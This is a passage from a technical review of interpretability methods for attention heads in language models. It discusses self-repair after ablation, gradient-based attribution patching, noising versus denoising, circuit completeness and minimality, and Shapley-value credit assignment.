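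McGrath and colleagues found that direct and ablation effects correlated poorly except in the late layers, and that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. To find out why, they recomputed the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Most other attention layers hardly changed, but the late MLP layers, which had been suppressing the predicted token, suppressed it less.

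The total compensation for each ablation is the sum of these changes. In the middle layers, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 had a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

The name "Hydra" fits only the part of the response in which other attention layers substitute for the ablated one. That part's share shrinks with depth. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less than they did before the ablation.

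McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that training sometimes damages components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer removes a large part of the model at once, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They used resample ablation and measured the centred logit of the correct next token. To focus on cases where a head was contributing, they also looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

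Many heads in the later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, Llama and other Pythia models. Later components only partly compensated for the ablated heads, so ablation still did some damage on average.

The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components made up for almost none of the direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing the head therefore improved the prediction. In Pythia-410M, one head in layer 20 had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to its ablation effects. Some of this variation may come from the values used to replace the head's output. McGrath and colleagues averaged over many resampled outputs because single ones gave very different results.

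Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its scale. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the divisor falls and every remaining contribution grows. Baroni and colleagues reported the same discrepancy as the error of direct logit attribution, while Rushing and Nanda count it as self-repair because they hold the divisor fixed when they compute the direct effect.

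When a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M is ablated, only the final normalisation can respond, because this model's MLP layers take the same input as the attention heads in the same layer. For one such head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the normalisation's divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. The choice of replacement values therefore affects how much repair occurs as well as how much damage the ablation does.

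The paper puts the normalisation's share at around 30%, but describes this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits and a repair of 0.3, normalisation would account for 0.15 logits under the first description and 0.09 under the second. The calculation used the direct effect, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. Rushing and Nanda treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists and advise against reading it as a precise estimate.

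Another part of the disagreement comes from individual MLP neurons that erase less after the ablation. On more than 40% of the tokens where a layer 30 head in Llama-7B was most active, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself. But the neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

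Rushing and Nanda also propose a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which many components make small corrections to a running prediction and several can do the same job. The first to act changes the residual stream in a way that makes the others less active. In support, they report that the backup name movers start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. They also mention, as anecdotal evidence against the hypothesis, that induction heads and the heads that supply them don't seem to be repaired.

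### Opposition in the intact model

The word "repair" suggests a reaction to damage. Two papers from 2026 find much of the same behaviour in models that nobody has damaged.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers is around −0.2, whereas independent vectors of this dimension would give almost exactly zero. Layers further apart do not show this opposition.

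To check that the earlier layer causes the opposition, they scaled its output up and down before it reached the next layer. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which would count as self-repair in an ablation study.

GPT-2 and the Phi models do not have this pattern. The GPT-2 result matters because much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In a Llama model, a direct score for a head in the middle layers may count output that the next layer cancels. The experiment compares the vectors written by whole layers, so it does not show how often this cancellation affects an answer. The cancelled part may be unrelated to the logits in question.

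Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the stronger claim that an ablation merely releases opposition that later components already exert in the intact model. A single ablation can't test this, since it compares only two states. In the five-head example, head C contributes 0 with B present and 2 with B gone. With B at half strength, C might contribute 1, which would mean it steadily counteracts B, or it might still contribute 0 and respond only when B is gone completely.

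Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and moved the components that carry the answer, the core, between their values on the two prompts. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, $\lambda = -1$ is the value from the partner prompt, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway. For each later component $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the correct answer and fitted a line:

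$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. In tests on four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

They then applied the method to the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they examined fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Moving the core from its normal value to the halfway point raises 10.7's contribution by about 0.89 logits. The five backup heads that fitted the line, including 11.6, which is not on Wang and colleagues' list, gain about 0.31 in total. These contributions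 may overlap, so the total is only a rough guide, but the comparison suggests that relaxed suppression contributes more to the repair on this task than the backup heads do.

The method may also explain some of the unevenness in Rushing and Nanda's results, because the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. A fixed replacement value falls at a different $\lambda$ for every pair of prompts, and far from zero when the head's two normal values are close together. Mean-ablating head 9.6 put $\lambda$ outside the range between $-1$ and 1 for 40% of the pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

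Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than their evidence. They studied one task in the larger models and one in GPT-2 small. A quadratic also predicted the responses better than a straight line fitted to the same points when they tested both at intermediate doses, and the response levels off at doses outside the range from $-1$ to 1. The experiment does make a sharp switch unlikely, at least for the components that fitted the line.

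They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to the normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because replacing a component's output with another normal value need not shrink the residual stream the way removing the output does, and because a difference between logits is less sensitive to the normalisation's divisor than a single large logit is.

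### Which measure to trust

One argument for preferring the direct effect when the two numbers differ is that it describes the run that actually took place. In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" and the backup heads contribute little. The logits that the backup heads supply after a knockout come from a different run, whose internal states may never occur on a real prompt. Someone who knew only the 5% loss would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they are the main source of the answer. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the ones most likely to be robust to ablation, which would make low ablation scores especially misleading. A procedure that repeatedly deletes the component with the smallest total effect could then discard the important ones first.

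The argument for the total effect is that calling a head important usually implies that the model's answer depends on it. If the model gives the same answer without the head, the answer didn't depend on it, whatever the head wrote to the residual stream. The total effect, including any repair by later components, is clearly the right measure for practical questions such as what will happen if someone prunes the head.

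Whether the direct or the total effect is the better measure of a head's importance depends on how the model compensates for ablation. When a backup component takes over, the direct effect describes the intact run more accurately, because the backup was not active in that run. When later components cancel part of what the head writes, the total effect is more accurate, because the cancellation already happens in the intact run and the direct effect ignores it. Much of the repair in Chinchilla and in the IOI circuit seems to come from later components cancelling less after the ablation, so the case for preferring direct effects is weaker than the backup heads alone would suggest.

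Direct effects are also unreliable for early heads. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. A head's output at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

Even heads at the final position can affect the output almost entirely through other heads. Wang and colleagues found four such heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) by path patching to the name movers' queries, and called them S-inhibition heads. These heads carry information about the repeated name, which steers the name movers away from "John". None of them was among the heads with a large direct effect. Yet when they replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name. Part of that swing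 comes from inserting contrary information. Randomising only the identity of the repeated name, while leaving its position intact, reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45.

Rushing and Nanda think the disagreement does limited harm to circuit discovery, which only involves deciding whether a head belongs in the circuit. A few heads usually have far larger effects than the rest, so one of these would still pass most cut-offs after losing half its measured effect to repair. They add that heads near the cut-off may be misclassified, and that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. It is nearly complete for the name movers, whose joint loss is 5%.

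## Gradient estimates of the ablation effect

Ablating every head in a model takes one forward pass per head on each prompt, and many more if the analyst wants a separate score for each token position. The backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of one output with respect to every intermediate value in the model. Analysts can use these slopes to predict the effects of all the ablations at once. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and a prompt of 100 tokens, this method is about 30,000 times faster than running the ablations.

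### The gradient on a head mask

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's write by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. With $M(\xi_h)$ for the metric at a given mask value, extending the tangent at $\xi_h = 1$ down to $\xi_h = 0$ gives

$$M(1) - M(0) \approx \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1} = w\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}.$$

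The left side is the zero-ablation effect on one prompt. The equality on the right is the chain rule applied to the masked write $\xi_h w$, and the dot product includes the head's writes at all token positions. Michel and colleagues use the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as the metric and average the absolute value over prompts:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,w(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}\,\right|.$$

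$I_h$ therefore estimates the average size of the change in loss when the head's output is set to zero, but not whether the loss rises or falls. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies the same score to a model with 66 billion parameters, scoring every head with one forward and one backward pass over the data.

Michel and colleagues also divide the scores in each layer by their Euclidean norm. This can distort comparisons between layers, because the top head in a layer can get a high score even when removing any single head in that layer does almost nothing.

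If the metric is a logit and the gradient passes only through the direct path, with later components and the final normalisation fixed, the estimate $w\cdot\partial M/\partial w$ is exactly the head's direct logit attribution (DLA) score. A full backward pass also includes every route through later components, so it estimates the total effect.

Using the loss instead of a logit introduces another factor. Gema and colleagues show that, along the direct path, the main term of the loss gradient is the correct token's unembedding direction multiplied by $-(1 - p(y))$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives that token. When $p(y) = 0.99$, the magnitude of this factor is 0.01. Prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently therefore add little to $I_h$, even if the head supplies the answer.

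### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces zero with the head's value $a$ on another prompt. It estimates the result of activation patching:

$$M(w) - M(a) \approx (w-a)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}\right|_{w}.$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the mask gradient again. The method takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda's version instead takes the gradient on the altered prompt and estimates how much of the metric would return if the head had its original value. The two versions use gradients at different points, so they can give different estimates for the same head.

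The gradient estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate is the sum of its estimates at each position. Nanda warns that estimates from different layers can't be added this way. An early head's gradient already includes its effects through later heads, so the sum would count some effects twice.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the metric curves between $w$ and $a$. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched activation patching well for head outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes. Because of normalisation, the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the residual stream, and a single head usually writes only a small part of the stream.

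### A backup that switches on

The five-head example shows how the estimate can fail even for a single head. Suppose the analyst scales B's write by $\xi$, and C adds 2 once $\xi$ falls below 0.5 but nothing before that. The contributions of D and E cancel, so the centred logit is

$$M(\xi) = 3\xi + C(\xi), \qquad C(\xi) = \begin{cases} 0 & \xi \ge 0.5\\ 2 & \xi < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

At $\xi = 1$ the slope is 3, so the estimated loss from removing B is 3, but the true loss is $M(1) - M(0) = 3 - 2 = 1$. C scores 0 because it writes nothing in the intact run.

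If C instead compensated gradually, adding $2(1-\xi)$, the slope would be $3 - 2 = 1$ and the estimate would be exact. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later components respond roughly in proportion to the signal, at least between the values they tested. Gradients may therefore capture much of the self-repair in real models, although they miss a backup that starts only after a large change.

Nanda suggests that the error can be useful. A linear estimate may identify a head as important when exact patching would not, because the model compensates for the full change. In the five-head example, the estimate of 3 is B's direct effect. But Nanda adds that the estimate for such a head may have the wrong sign, so it does not reliably measure the direct effect.

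### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, uses the average slope between the two values instead of the slope at one end. For a single head,

$$\mathrm{IG}(h) = (w-a)\cdot\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}\right|_{a+\alpha(w-a)} d\alpha = M(w) - M(a).$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus if the metric has no jumps along the path. In practice, analysts approximate the integral by averaging gradients at a few points.

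Suppose C turns on steadily as B's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The slope of the metric is then $3 - 10 = -7$ during this transition, which covers 20% of the path, and 3 on the remaining 80%. The average is $0.8\times 3 - 0.2\times 7 = 1$, the true loss. Sampling the gradient only at 0.25 and 0.75 would miss the transition and give 3 again. If C turned on instantaneously, more samples would not help, because the slope is 3 on both sides of the jump.

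For one head, this calculation indirectly computes $M(a)$, which a single forward pass gives directly. To keep the speed advantage, an analyst has to move many heads together and score them all at each step, but the scores are no longer each head's own ablation effect. If the analyst scales B and C down together in the gradual version, B scores 2 and C scores 1. These add up to 3, the loss from removing both, but their separate ablation effects are 1 and 0. The joint path divides credit between the two heads, and a different path could divide it differently.

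### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, identify two common reasons why attribution patching gives a low score to a component that matters.

One case where the linear estimate fails is a saturated softmax. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid function of the attention score, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head's score for "Mary", relative to the other tokens, is 6, which gives an attention weight of 0.998. If the key from another prompt lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is $8\times 0.0025 = 0.02$.

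To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the other prompt with the original keys to get new attention weights $A'$, and estimate the effect as

$$(A - A')\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}.$$

They treat keys in a similar way. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, attribution patching had badly underestimated many queries and keys, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement on the task they plotted. Nanda had found good estimates for queries and keys on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so a successful check on one model and task does not guarantee accuracy on another.

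The correction covers only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds into directly. Some earlier heads matter because they change where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do in the IOI circuit. The method still estimates their effect with a gradient through the later head's softmax.

The other cause is cancellation. In the erasure example, an early head adds 2 to the logit difference and later heads remove 1.8 of it, so the total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the erasure by 10%, the estimate becomes $2 - 1.98 = 0.02$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the erasure gives an estimate of 2, which raises the average. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer.

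GradDrop helps to find such heads but does not measure their total effect. If the erasure were complete, the true effect would be 0, yet in a twelve-layer model GradDrop would still give the head a score of about 0.18. Kramár and colleagues accept false positives of this kind because they use the estimates only to choose the order in which to run activation patching, which then exposes the false positives. They also patch random subsets of the components too far down the list to patch individually, which puts a statistical bound on the effects they may have missed.

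### Agreement with interventions

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares a related method, LTP, with exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 IOI prompts. LTP starts from the target token's unembedding vector and carries it backwards through linear approximations of each layer. It needs no altered prompt. Unlike an ordinary gradient, it gives fixed weights to the paths through a head's values, queries and keys.

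| Measure of agreement with activation patching | Result |
|---|---:|
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 |
| Overlap between the two top-20 lists | 70% |
| Spearman rank correlation, causally effective heads | 0.905 |
| Spearman rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |

Jantsch and colleagues attribute the low correlation over all heads to the roughly 900 heads with a negligible effect, whose order is mostly noise. The 0.905 figure covers only heads that exact patching had already shown to matter, and an analyst with only the estimates would not know which heads those were. The overlap between the two top-20 lists is a better guide to practical use. Six of LTP's top 20 heads were not in the top 20 by patching.

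LTP also traces the logit of a single token, so its scores omit any contribution a head makes by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore misses suppressive mechanisms.

Agreement was weaker in a study of translation. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could choose words that depend on earlier sentences, such as a pronoun of the correct gender. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen token, rather than ablating the head, and recorded the change in accuracy. For example, they made a head attend from a pronoun to the noun it refers to. They then compared the change in accuracy with the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weight.

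Across six settings with EuroLLM and Qwen models, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.42 over all combinations of head and token pair, and from 0.62 to 0.88 over the combinations where the intervention raised accuracy. Maka and colleagues explain that forcing attention onto one token takes it away from others, and the damage depends on what the head was using those tokens for. The gradient with respect to the chosen weight does not include this damage.

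The choice of loss also mattered a lot. They used average precision, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each gradient ranking picked out the interventions that clearly improved accuracy. Rankings based on their main loss, which compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives, scored between 0.45 and 0.68. Rankings based on the ordinary negative log-probability of the correct word scored below 0.04 in six of seven settings, probably because a head can make the correct word more probable without helping the model choose it over the alternatives, as head E does for names.

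Maka and colleagues used the gradients to choose the top 3% of combinations, then ran the real intervention on those. For the nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pronoun translation, this would take 175 GPU hours instead of 5,824. On the IOI task, where the correlation was 0.67, the top 3% included every combination that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60. Gradient estimates can therefore work well for choosing which combinations to test, even when they are too inaccurate to report as ablation effects.

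### Absolute values and pruning

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value on each example before averaging, because positive and negative effects can otherwise cancel. If a head raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average absolute effect is 1, but its signed average is 0 even though the model's answers depend on it.

Like any unsigned ranking, this one does not distinguish heads that hurt the answer from heads that help. Harmful heads are not rare. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. An explanation of how the model produces its answer has to separate these two groups.

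Averaging absolute values also keeps estimation errors from cancelling. When Maka and colleagues set three heads' attention to a range of values, the gradients on single examples changed sign from one value to the next, while the average over examples varied smoothly. Averaging signed gradients removes much of this noise. Averaging absolute values instead can give a head with no real effect a positive score just because its gradient is erratic.

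These drawbacks matter less for pruning, which aims to delete heads while changing the model's loss as little as possible. A small absolute score suggests that a head is safe to remove. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper bound on the rise in loss after pruning. Removing the heads with the smallest scores minimises the main, first-order part of that bound, though a second-order part remains. In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted 10 to 40 of a model's 48 heads on each of 40 tabular datasets. Deleting the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of 160 cases.

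Michel and colleagues even found that pruning by $I_h$ worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head alone. With $I_h$, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned for a classification task, without a noticeable drop in performance.

The estimate can do better than the measured effects it approximates because those effects are measured with every other head still in place. If the analyst has already pruned C in the five-head example, removing B has an effect of 3 instead of 1, which matches the gradient estimate for the case where C switched on abruptly. The two scores also used different metrics, loss for $I_h$ and translation quality or accuracy for the measured effects, so redundancy may not fully explain the difference.

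A score can be useful for pruning but show little about what a head contributes. *Entropy Meets Importance* points out that a head focused on a few tokens and one that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable. Gradient estimates, like ablation itself, also depend on the choice of replacement value. For example, head E scores 1 on the mask gradient but 0 under attribution patching between two prompts.

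## Necessary, sufficient and redundant heads

An ablation effect, whether measured or estimated from gradients, shows what one head contributes while all the other heads are still working. Head C in the five-head example scores zero on this measure, yet it adds 2 to the output when B is removed. To detect heads like C, an analyst has to change the state of the other heads too. The simplest way is to start from a run in which the model already fails to give the correct answer.

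### Patching in both directions

Activation patching uses two prompts that match except for some detail that changes the answer. On the clean prompt $x$, the model shows the behaviour under study, and on the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$ it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. In noising, the analyst runs the clean prompt and gives the head its value from the corrupted one. In denoising, the analyst runs the corrupted prompt and gives the head its clean value. With $M$ measuring support for the clean prompt's answer in both cases, the effects are

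$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Noise}(h) &= M(x) - M\big(x;\,h\leftarrow w(\tilde{x})\big),\\
\mathrm{Denoise}(h) &= M\big(\tilde{x};\,h\leftarrow w(x)\big) - M(\tilde{x}).
\end{aligned}$$

Noising, which is the same operation as counterfactual ablation, tests whether the model needs the head's clean output to keep the answer. Denoising tests whether that output is enough to recover the answer. Yin and Steinhardt selected function vector heads using a form of denoising that restores an average output.

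Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric and illustrate this with two logical cases. Suppose two heads, P and Q, feed the output, and the metric is 1 if the model gives the clean answer and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Either head suffices (OR) | Both heads needed (AND) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, P noised | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, P and Q noised | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
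| Corrupted, P denoised | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, P and Q denoised | 1 | 1 |

In the OR case, noising either head alone has no effect, so an analyst who ran only that test would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either head restores the whole answer. In the AND case, an analyst can identify both heads by noising, but neither by denoising one at a time. Backup heads produce something close to the OR case.

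The AND case often arises when one component depends on an earlier one. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising either one destroys the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean output already includes the head's contribution, but denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A late component can therefore be enough to restore an answer that also depends on several earlier ones.

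In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also describe a case in which contributions add up, which they call an ADDER gate. They propose searching for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because if one keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label.

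They also conclude that gradient-based searches in the noising direction miss OR gates entirely, while searches that remove connections one after another find part of each gate. After such a search removes one of two redundant connections, removing the other does damage, so the search keeps it in the circuit.

Stating the direction of patching is safer than relying on the words "necessary" and "sufficient", which sources use inconsistently. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, follows Heimersheim and Nanda in linking noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses the labels, describing noising (patching from corrupted to clean) as a way to find sufficient components. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves write "denoising" at one point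 in the OR example where the argument requires "noising".

### Removing and replacing a selected set

Accounting for a behaviour in a real model usually takes several heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, select sets of heads in Pythia-410M and test each set as a whole. Their prompts contain 200 symbols of two kinds in varying proportions, followed by a request to choose between two words, neither of which is correct. They measure the change in the logit difference between the words when the count of one symbol rises from 50 to 150, and call this change the count effect, $\Delta$.

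To find the heads responsible, they rank all 384 by how much their direct logit attribution (DLA) differs between the two counts. They keep 192, reduce these to 48 by intervening on one head at a time, and then add heads greedily to a set of at most twelve. At each step, they score the whole set with two tests. Removal sets the heads' writes to zero and measures how much of the count effect disappears. Replacement gives the heads their average writes from the opposite count and measures how closely the resulting change in output, $\Gamma$, matches the count effect:

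$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{replacement} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

A perfect score is 1 on both. If $\Delta = 2$, a replacement that moves the output by 1.7 scores 0.85, and so does one that overshoots by moving it 2.3. Li and colleagues average the replacement score over both directions, high to low count and low to high.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Replacement |
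|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of the counted symbol first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All of the counted symbol last | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored below 0.08 on both tests. The selected heads also affect a more ordinary task, judging which of two states was supported by more written reports. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets.

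Li and colleagues warn, however, that these results do not show that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork, because the other heads and the MLP layers keep running during replacement and the selected heads may depend on them. They add that a high removal score alone could reflect general disruption. They use "necessity" and "sufficiency" to refer only to the two tests.

The effect of adding a head also depended on which heads were already in the set. In pools of eight shortlisted heads, 17% to 31% of the measured additions lowered the combined score. Some of these heads may interfere with the others. However, the scores also penalise overshooting, so adding a head that pushes in the right direction can lower the score if the set already pushes far enough.

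### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how well a set of heads works by itself. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 heads. When all other heads are mean-ablated, the average logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the original performance.

Faithfulness, like noising, can miss redundant heads. If a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, either one alone is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. In the five-head example, a circuit of A, B, D and E gives the full total of 3 without C. Wang and colleagues therefore add two tests that compare performance after further ablations. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ that of the full model.

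A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. The circuit of A, B, D and E fails when $K$ contains only B, because the circuit's total drops to 0 while the model, which still has C, drops only to 2.

There are too many subsets to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and the circuit passed with small scores. It failed when they used a greedy search to find the worst subsets, which scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

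A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, shows why the completeness test is useful. It comes within 0.1 of the full model, so it is more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but testing it with random subsets and whole classes of heads is enough to show that it is incomplete.

Minimality tests whether each head $v$ deserves its place. For every head there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference:

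$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\big|.$$

Every head in the IOI circuit scored at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low threshold of about 0.036. The analyst can also choose a different $K$ for each head, so passing shows only that the head matters in some state of the circuit. For example, head C passes with a score of 2 if $K$ contains B, even though removing C from the intact model changes nothing.

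Other papers use "completeness" for a different test. Chen, Yang and colleagues remove the entire circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. To pass this test, a circuit has to include every branch of an OR gate, since any remaining branch would preserve the behaviour. It needs only one branch of each AND gate.

### Shapley values

Completeness and minimality evaluate a circuit and its members, but do not divide the credit between heads. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does. It treats the heads as players who join a team one at a time, and gives each head its average contribution over all possible orders of joining. Let $v(S)$ be the metric when only the heads in $S$ are active, adjusted so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and let $S_\pi(h)$ be the heads that come before $h$ in order $\pi$. With $n$ heads,

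$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(S_\pi(h)\cup\{h\}\big) - v\big(S_\pi(h)\big)\Big].$$

To divide the credit between B and C, we leave the other three heads in place. The contributions of D and E cancel, and A acts only through B, so the total is 0 with neither B nor C, 3 with B alone, 2 with C alone, and 3 with both.

| Order of adding the heads | Contribution of B | Contribution of C |
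|---|---:|---:|
| B, then C | 3 | 0 |
| C, then B | 1 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

The two Shapley values add up to 3, the loss from removing both heads. B's contribution of 1 when it joins last is its ordinary ablation effect, and its contribution of 3 when it joins first is the amount recovered by restoring B while C is still missing. For two heads, the Shapley value is therefore the average of a removal effect and a restoration effect. With more heads, it also includes the head's contribution when only some of the others are present.

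*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The scores add up to the total, heads that contribute identically get identical scores, and a head that never changes the metric gets zero. If the metric is a sum of two others, each head's score is the sum of its scores on those two. These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to split a total, but it does not predict the result of any particular intervention. For example, B's score is 2, but no experiment on B and C produces a change of 2 for B.

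The main obstacle is cost. The calculation needs the metric for every subset of heads, which is far too many even in GPT-2 small. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, estimate the values for a multilingual model with the same number of heads, using three shortcuts:

- They sample random orders instead of using all of them.
- They stop following an order once fewer than half the heads remain active.
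- They stop sampling a head once they can be reasonably confident that its value is positive, since they only want to find harmful heads.

Stopping at half the heads makes the estimates mostly reflect how a head behaves in a largely intact model, as Held and Yang intend. The scores need not add up to the model's total performance. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same cut-off.

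Unlike Michel and colleagues' gradient score, these values can be positive or negative. Held and Yang removed the heads with negative values, between four and nine for each language, from a model fine-tuned in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose in all fifteen languages, significantly in twelve. Removing the same number of heads, chosen by the gradient score, never did better and lowered accuracy in three languages. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other fourteen languages, so even a value averaged over all orders holds only for a given set of prompts.

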